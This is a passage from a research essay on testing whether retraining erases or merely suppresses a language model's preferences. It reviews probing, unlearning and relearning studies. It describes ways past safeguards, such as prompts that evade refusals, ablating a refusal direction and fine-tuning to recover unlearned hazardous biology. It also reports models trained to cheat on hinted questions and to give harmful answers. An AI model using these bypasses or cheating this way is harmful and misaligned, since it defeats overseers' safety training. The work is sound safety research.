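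Tsatsos's labels describe which requests a model should refuse, and he didn't measure how the models behaved. The study therefore shows that a label can stay readable through considerable retraining, but not whether the models' preferences stayed the same. A preference test would need options like those in XSTest, whose wording reveals as little as possible about the answer.

### Planting preferences that the text cannot reveal

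Researchers can also invent both the options and the preferences. They make up 400 items with names such as "tavrik" and "olsept" and draw each item's utility at random from a standard normal distribution. They then fine-tune a model on choices between the items until it chooses with the probabilities those utilities imply. If a tavrik has utility 1.2, an olsept has utility 0.2, and each has variance 1, the target probability of choosing the tavrik is Φ(1.0/√2), or about 0.76.

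This is the original model. To create the edited model, the researchers draw a second set of 400 utilities, independent of the first, and retrain the model until its choices follow those instead. They fit a probe on the edited model's activations for 300 of the items, using the first set of utilities as labels, and test it on the other 100.

If the edited model has retained nothing of the first set of preferences, the expected correlation on the test items is 0, because the utilities were assigned at random and can't be predicted from the items' names or the new preferences. With 100 test items, the standard error is 1/√99, or about 0.10, so a correlation of 0.30 would be hard to dismiss. But if the true correlation were 0.20, the test would reach the usual 5% threshold only about half the time. Dividing the items into four groups and testing on each in turn would use all 400 and reduce the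 standard error to roughly 0.05.

The design also needs a control model that starts from the same point and learns only the second set. Its activations can't contain the first set, so a clearly positive correlation there would indicate a mistake, such as nearly identical names in the training and test items. A stricter control would first learn a third, unrelated set of utilities and then the second. It would go through as much training as the edited model and also have one set of preferences overwritten by another, but it would never have learned the first set.

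A frozen probe can contribute much less information of its own in this design. It can memorise the utilities of the 300 training items, but these contain no information about the other 100. To predict those, it has to find something in the activations that tracks value across items. The test can therefore miss surviving preferences if the model stores each utility as a separate association, since the model could then choose well without any common direction for a probe to find. Researchers should first check that a probe can recover the first set from the original model.

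Three hundred items may be too few to train the probe. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks, and in Galatolo and Beloucif's experiments the benefit of extra labelled pairs levelled off only after about 500. Invented items are easy to produce, so researchers could use several thousand if the probe fails that check.

Drawing the utilities at random also avoids the uncertain baseline of the "surprise" experiment, where a probe could partly predict the condition before the model had learned the rule. If the utilities are random, a probe should predict them no better than chance before the first round of training, and any later success has to come from that training.

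A positive result could come from a memory of former choices or from a record of how far retraining moved each item, and it would not show which. The random draw rules out only explanations that don't depend on the model having once learned the old preferences.

The main limitation is that planted preferences may be shallower than ordinary ones. A chat model's reluctance to help with fraud draws on what it has learned about victims, laws and lies, and many stages of training have reinforced it. Its preference for a tavrik has no reasons behind it and comes from a few thousand questions in a single format. Nobody knows whether retraining is more likely to overwrite such a preference or to suppress it. Retraining might overwrite it more easily than an ordinary preference, in which case failing to find it would be weak evidence about preferences from ordinary training. The preference might also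 be easier to suppress, if the first round of training added only a small adjustment that the second could cancel.

This limitation is hard to avoid because the design works by making preferences resemble the arbitrary facts in unlearning studies. Researchers could make the preferences more natural by giving the items invented properties, such as a material or a smell, and basing the utilities on those. But a probe could then rebuild the old ranking from descriptions again, so the control model's expected score would no longer be zero. That score would still measure how much a probe can achieve from descriptions alone, and the edited model's lead over the control would be the evidence for a surviving trace. Researchers could see whether that lead shrinks or grows as the preferences become more like ordinary ones.

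## Whether the leftover information can still steer choices or return

If a probe recovers the planted preferences and the control models rule out guesswork, the edited model still contains information from the first round of training. That information may be a ranking that could drive choices again, which would mean the old preferences were suppressed, or only an inert record of one, which would mean they were replaced. More probing can't distinguish the two. Researchers have to intervene, either by removing the information to see whether the model's choices change, or by training the model a little further to see whether the old choices return.

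### Information that a model does not use

Elazar and colleagues developed a test of the first kind, called amnesic probing. Researchers take the direction that a probe reads and subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along it. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

x′ = x − (w·x)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the reading w·x is 2. Subtracting 2w from x gives (0.8, −0.6), whose reading along w is 0. The reading along (0.8, −0.6), a direction at right angles to w, is 1 both before and after the subtraction.

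The model continues computing from the changed vector, and the researchers check whether its answers change. Since they can often find the same information along another direction with a new probe, they keep fitting probes and removing the corresponding directions until linear probes no longer work. They also remove the same number of random directions to see how much damage comes from removing directions in general.

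Removing random directions is a lenient control. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of the activation vector's squared length, probably much less than a direction that tracks something prominent. A stricter control would remove a direction that encodes an unrelated property as strongly as the tested direction encodes the old preference.

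In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) describe information that a model barely used. They studied passages that language models can recite, such as the opening of a common software licence, and wrote paraphrases that the models could not recite. They fitted a probe to tell memorised passages from paraphrases, then tested it on a passage left out of the fitting. At the fourth layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, the probe was 64 points more accurate than one fitted to tell two sets of paraphrases apart.

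Removing the probe's direction at that layer cut the lead to 16 points, but the model recited the memorised text almost as well as before. The text's log-probability fell by at most 0.116 per token, so an average token kept at least 89% of its former probability (e^−0.116 ≈ 0.89).

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a model can recite a licence by predicting each next word without representing the passage as memorised. A utility is more closely connected to a choice between two options than that representation is to recitation. The signal also partly persisted deeper in the model, where later layers could still have used it.

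When Rupa and Andy instead trained the model to give memorised and control text the same reading along the probe's direction, recall fell by 3.25 nats per token, leaving each token about 4% as probable as before. This training can alter any weight that affects the reading, including weights with other functions, so the larger drop doesn't show that the direction causes the recitation. Changing the activations while keeping the weights fixed is a better way to find out what a direction does.

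Removing information can also mislead researchers when the model's usual choices stay the same. Suppose two activations each carry the kayak's lead of 0.6 over the horse, and the model chooses by their average. If researchers remove one, the lead falls to 0.3 and the model picks the kayak 62% of the time instead of 73%. Counting changes in the usual choice would miss this effect. Such duplication could explain why Gilg and colleagues changed so few of Gemma's choices by removing a direction that had strong effects when they added it. Researchers should therefore record probabilities as well as choices.

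### What removal would do in an edited model

A fully suppressed preference has no effect on present choices, so removing it should change nothing, just as if it were an unused record. Partial suppression and replacement predict something else. Take the edited model that prefers the horse by 0.8 and therefore picks the kayak 21% of the time. Removing the direction that encodes the old ranking could have any of these effects:

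| How the edited model comes to choose the horse | Kayak's lead after removal | Kayak chosen |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a correction of −1.4 to the old lead of 0.6 | −1.4 | 8% |
| It computes the new ranking along the old direction | 0 | 50% |
| It computes the new ranking elsewhere, and the old one is blocked or unused | −0.8 | 21% |

If training added a correction, the old preference still pulls the model towards the kayak, so removing it makes the model choose the horse even more often. If training reused the old direction, removing that direction also removes the new preference and leaves the model indifferent. A researcher therefore needs to report whether the model chose the horse more or less often after the removal, because that distinguishes the two cases.

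These predictions assume that the direction encodes only a ranking. A direction fitted to old utilities may also track features such as cost or danger, which the new ranking could use too. Repeating the removal in a control model that learned the new preferences but never had the old ones would show how much of the change comes from these shared features.

### Answers that a model refuses to give

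A model that refuses to answer a question may still represent the answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used prompts written to get around refusals to obtain numbers that three chat models often decline to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. The models had two to nine billion parameters. Many of these quantities are ill-defined, and the researchers were interested only in which number a model would produce.

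They took activations from a harmless sentence that only named the occupation, country or person, and fitted linear probes to predict the numbers. For occupations, the probes' predictions correlated with the answers of the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, at around 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some.

They then ran a version of the frozen-probe test. They fitted probes on the base models, which have had no chat training and don't refuse, using the base models' own answers as labels. When applied unchanged to the chat models, these probes often predicted the chat models' answers about as well as probes fitted on the chat models. The probes did best on countries and considerably worse on political figures and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that chat training suppresses the expression of this information without removing or moving it.

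The result shows that directions survive chat training, but they may carry only general knowledge about jobs. A probe can estimate the share of women among nurses or roofers from what any competent model represents about those jobs. The comparison has no text-only baseline to separate this general knowledge from the model's particular answers.

To test whether the chat models use the information, the researchers asked them which of two occupations or countries ranked higher on a given attribute. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each type, about 3% of the possible pairs of occupations, and fitted a score to each item, much as other researchers fit utilities to choices. For occupations in Gemma-2-9B, the scores for IQ and share of women had rank correlations above 0.7 with the probe's predictions.

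Shrivastava and Holtzman write that the models "actively use" the decoded information, but they didn't remove it to see whether the comparisons changed. The number and the comparison could both come from a common source that the probe's direction merely reflects. The comparisons also needed a prompt that bypassed refusals, so they don't show that the information influences answers while the refusal is working. Gemma-2-9B had refused the question about women for only 10% of occupations, compared with 80% for IQ, so one of the two best examples concerns information that the model would usually give anyway.

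Models may also make up part of the elicited answers in response to the prompt. The researchers suggest this because probes on activations from the eliciting prompts usually predicted the answers better than probes on activations from the harmless sentence. The same doubt would apply if a researcher got an edited model to state its old preferences.

Refusal training, like much unlearning, is also an easier case for suppression than a preference edit, because it supplies no new answer to compete with the old one.

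### Removing what blocks the old answers

If something blocks the old answers, removing it should bring them back. Subtracting a direction to test this adds no facts to the model, so an answer that returns must come from information the model still had.

In an informal project, a researcher tried it on six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had modified to unlearn hazardous biology. The original model answered 73.2% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

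The first idea was that unlearning had taught the models to refuse. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls refusal in many chat models. The researcher found a clean refusal direction in only one of the six models, a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the model did no better on biology, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Ordinary refusal was therefore not what held the answers back in that model.

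The second idea was to remove the average difference between the unlearned model's activations and the original's on biology questions. This worked much better:

| Unlearning method | Share of the loss recovered | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |

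Removing control directions brought no significant recovery, and general ability stayed about the same. The other two models showed no confirmed recovery. For each method that trains on outputs, including NPO and IDK-AP, the researcher tried 16 configurations and reported the best, which makes the results for those methods look slightly better.

The scores also overstate how much knowledge returned. When the researcher had the two RMU models explain a sample of their changed answers, the explanation supported the correct answer in only 40% to 47% of cases. In others, it contradicted the choice or had little to do with it. The NPO model produced incoherent text throughout, so its 64% figure is hard to interpret. Even so, the RMU results are good evidence that some knowledge survived. Part of it became usable once the researcher removed the shift RMU had caused in the activations.

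For a preference edit, the average difference is probably the wrong thing to remove, because increases and decreases can cancel out. If training lowered the kayak by 0.8 and raised the horse by 0.6, the average change is only −0.1. Researchers could instead take the average change for the options that training lowered, subtract the average change for those it raised, and remove the resulting direction. If training left the old ranking intact and added a correction on top, this should restore the preference for the kayak. If the new ranking replaced the old one, the model should become indifferent, or perhaps follow a preference it had before either round of training.

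### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In a relearning test, researchers train the model a little more and check whether the old answers return. But a model that never knew a fact can learn it from the added training data, so the researchers may mistake a newly learned answer for one it had retained.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) addresses this problem by dividing the facts that a model was supposed to lose into two groups, fine-tuning the unlearned model on one, and testing it on the other. The groups come from the same distribution, but nobody could guess the tested facts from the retrained ones. For example, knowing where some invented authors were born doesn't help you guess where the others were born. If the model recovers birthplaces it wasn't retrained on, it must still have stored them.

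For facts learned during pretraining, this retraining brought accuracy back to 88% of its level before unlearning. That figure includes correct guesses and any facts the unlearning had missed, but it is still strong evidence that the methods left much of the information in the weights.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the facts came from an extra round of fine-tuning rather than from pretraining. Experiments on planted preferences may have the same problem, because models also learn those preferences by fine-tuning. A method that completely removes a planted preference might only suppress an ordinary one.

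An even stricter version uses retraining data unrelated to the removed material. The researcher with the six Llama models fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The RMU model's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, nearly its original 73.2%. ILU-RMU rose to 57.8%, NPO to 49.3%, and IDK-AP only from 35.2% to 40.4%. A gradient-difference model rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its score on a general knowledge test also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had evidently damaged this model's general ability, and the mathematics training repaired it. A relearning test therefore also needs to measure general ability, to distinguish this kind of repair from recovery of the removed material in particular.

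### How much news text comes back

Reisizadeh and colleagues used a less strict design. They fine-tuned unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the BBC news text in MUSE, then measured verbatim recall of the forget set and answers to questions about it. Their own probe-adversarial method trains a model to resist decoders. SAM is an earlier method designed to resist relearning.

| Method | Verbatim recall before | After | Answers to questions before | After |
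|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| Probe-adversarial | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

The original model scored 56.3 on verbatim recall and 63.7 on the questions. NPO's verbatim score recovered from near zero to about three quarters of the original model's, which looks like a suppressed memory returning.

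But two of the methods ended well above the original model's score of 56.3, one of them at 78.9. Bringing back what the original model knew should not raise the score above the original. The retraining probably taught these models some of the text used in the test, in which case it would have taught the other models some of it too. Running the same 75 steps on a model that had never seen the articles would show how much of NPO's 41.5 is new learning.

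The question scores are a little easier to trust because none exceeds the original model's. The models also recovered much less on the questions. The NPO model regained 8.8 of the 22.4 points it had lost, about 39%, and the probe-adversarial model regained 22% of its loss.

All the models had the same retraining, so the gap between 41.5 and 26.8 still suggests that making text harder to decode also made it harder to bring back. This is some of the best evidence that what probes and decoders find is connected with what can return. The paper's text reports reductions of 61% and 19% relative to SAM, but the figures above give only 35% and 10%.

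The pattern also did not repeat on TOFU's invented authors, where making the answers harder to decode did not reduce what relearning could recover. The probe-adversarial model started at 13.0 and the NPO model at 18.6, but both reached 20.4 after relearning.

### Behaviour that returns by another route

A behaviour can also return even if retraining doesn't undo the change that removed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to weaken a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general set of instructions and answers, in which only about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, and the rate rose to 61%.

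Fine-tuning restored almost none of the part of the weights that writes along the refusal direction, so it did not simply undo the edit. Across all experiments, which included a second edit to make answers shorter, fine-tuning restored on average 0.4% of the removed component. Even where refusals returned, the figure was only about 1%. Models that regained more of the component did not recover significantly more of their old behaviour.

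Glass and colleagues also gave unedited models the same fine-tuning, which raised their refusal rate only from 90% to 94%, so the training has little effect on refusals in a model that already refuses. They did not find out how the edited models started refusing again. The models may have used other components that already recognised harmful requests, in which case much of the old disposition was still stored somewhere the edit had not affected. Or they may have learned to refuse from scratch, using the few refusals in the data.

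Some evidence supports fresh learning. A form of reinforcement learning that gave a much weaker signal in favour of refusing left the refusal rate at 7%, although the data and settings differed in other ways. The missing control is a model that never learned to refuse. If the same fine-tuning raised its refusal rate from near zero to 61%, the return of refusals would not be evidence that the old preference had remained stored.

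For preferences, this means that if the old ranking returns, researchers can't infer that it was still stored where a probe had read it. An edit that is still visible in the weights may also not be secure, so researchers need to measure the model's choices again after further training.

### Training that makes a behaviour slow to return

A behaviour that fails to return may still be stored in the model, because training can make the model resist attempts to bring it back. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, trained the misbehaviour away, and then tried to bring it back. One model cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint towards a wrong answer. Another, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave harmful answers to many kinds of unrelated questions.

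The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning on good answers with two kinds of reinforcement learning. In the standard kind, the model writes complete answers to a prompt during training. In PEARL, the researchers' own method, it also continues from the middle of a bad answer, so that it learns to recover after it has started to misbehave.

The table shows how often a hint switched the cheating model, built on GPT-OSS-20B, from a correct answer to the planted wrong one. It gives this rate for each method right after suppression, after further training on 2,000 examples from the cheating data, and after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

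| Suppression method | Immediately | After cheating data | After unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Before suppression, the rate was 70.3%. Fine-tuning and standard reinforcement learning perform almost as well as PEARL at first but much worse later, so a low score right after an edit is weak evidence of how long the suppression will last. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, ordinary fine-tuning resisted 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did.

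GPT-OSS-20B followed the hints 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to cheat, so the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% after unrelated training could be a drift back towards that original tendency. It could also come from a stored habit, since the reasoning examples don't teach cheating. An edited preference might likewise drift towards whatever the model preferred before it acquired the old preferences, and researchers would have to measure those earlier preferences to know.

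The result is more striking for the model trained on insecure code. He and colleagues retrained its suppressed versions on up to 18,000 examples of such code and had several other language models judge the answers. According to one judge, harmful answers reached 13.3% in the version suppressed with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.5% in the PEARL version. The same comparison has a row with the unclear label "base organism", which appears to describe a model that had not previously been trained on insecure code. By the same judge, its harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 30.3%, close to the 29.5% that the main judge found in the original misbehaving model.

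If this reading of the row is right, models that had once misbehaved picked up the behaviour more slowly than a model that never had. They could not have stored less of it than a model that began with none. Suppression training had made them resistant, and that resistance outweighed any advantage from having learned the behaviour before. A slow return is therefore poor evidence for replacement unless the control model has been through the same kind of suppression.

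### Both tests applied to preferences

With planted preferences, researchers can use Deeb and Roger's design almost unchanged. They briefly retrain the edited model on the old choices among 200 of the 400 invented items, then test it on the other 200. Because the utilities are random, the choices used for retraining contain no information about the other 200 items.

The informative test pairs are those that the old and new utilities rank in opposite orders, about half of all pairs. Before retraining, the edited model might choose the old favourite in 25% of them. Retraining could raise this rate just by disturbing the new preferences, but that should only move it towards 50%. A rate reliably above 50% requires information about the old ranking. If the 200 test items form 100 separate pairs, about 50 will have flipped, and the standard error is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. The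 rate would have to reach about 64%, two standard errors above 50%, to be convincing, so it would be better to use more items.

The control is the model that learned an unrelated set of utilities before the new ones, and it gets the same retraining on the old choices. Because it went through the same kind of edit, it should have similar resistance. If it also rises above 50% on the untrained items, information about those items has leaked.

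With ordinary preferences, the control's score matters more because the old choices are partly predictable from each other. A model retrained to prefer kayaks and canoes to horses will probably also prefer a rowing boat to a donkey. Suppose the retrained control makes 65% of the old choices on new options and the edited model makes 80%. The 65% could come from learning a general rule, so only the other 15 points suggest that the old ranking survived. Researchers could also fine-tune both models on unrelated mathematics, which reveals none of the old choices, and see whether only the edited model moves towards the old ranking.

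The removal test uses the same two models. If a probe reads the old ranking better from the edited model than from the control, researchers remove the probe's direction to see whether the model's choices change. They also retrain a separate copy to see whether the old ranking returns. In the table, "yes" means the effect is clearly larger than in the control and, for removal, also larger than the effect of removing comparable unrelated directions.

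| Does removal change choices? | Do untrained old choices return? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, towards the new option | Yes | Partial suppression: the old ranking still pulls against the new one and can regain control |
| Yes, towards the new option | No | The old ranking still affects choices, but retraining failed to free it, perhaps because of learned resistance |
| Yes, towards indifference | No | Replacement: the direction now carries the new ranking |
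| Yes, towards indifference | Yes | The direction carries the new ranking, and a copy of the old one survives elsewhere |
| No | Yes | Full suppression, or a stored record that retraining made usable |
| No | No | An inert record, or tests too weak to find a suppressed preference |

It is hard to tell whether an edited model still computes its old ranking but blocks it from affecting choices, or only stores information from which the ranking could be rebuilt. In the second case, the model might store how far training moved each item. Retraining it on some old choices could teach it to subtract those changes, and the old choices left out of the retraining would then return as well. Subtracting the direction suspected of blocking the ranking, without any retraining, would help distinguish the two cases. If the old choices return immediately, the model must already have been computing a ranking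 that could drive them.

The results are hardest to interpret when both tests are negative, because removal may have missed a duplicate of the information and retraining may have been too short. Researchers can check the strength of both tests on a model whose preference they suppressed on purpose. For example, they could leave the original model's weights unchanged and add a small trained layer near the output that reverses its choices, so that the old ranking is certainly intact. If brief retraining doesn't bring back the old choices in that model, the same failure in an edited model is very weak evidence that the ranking is gone.
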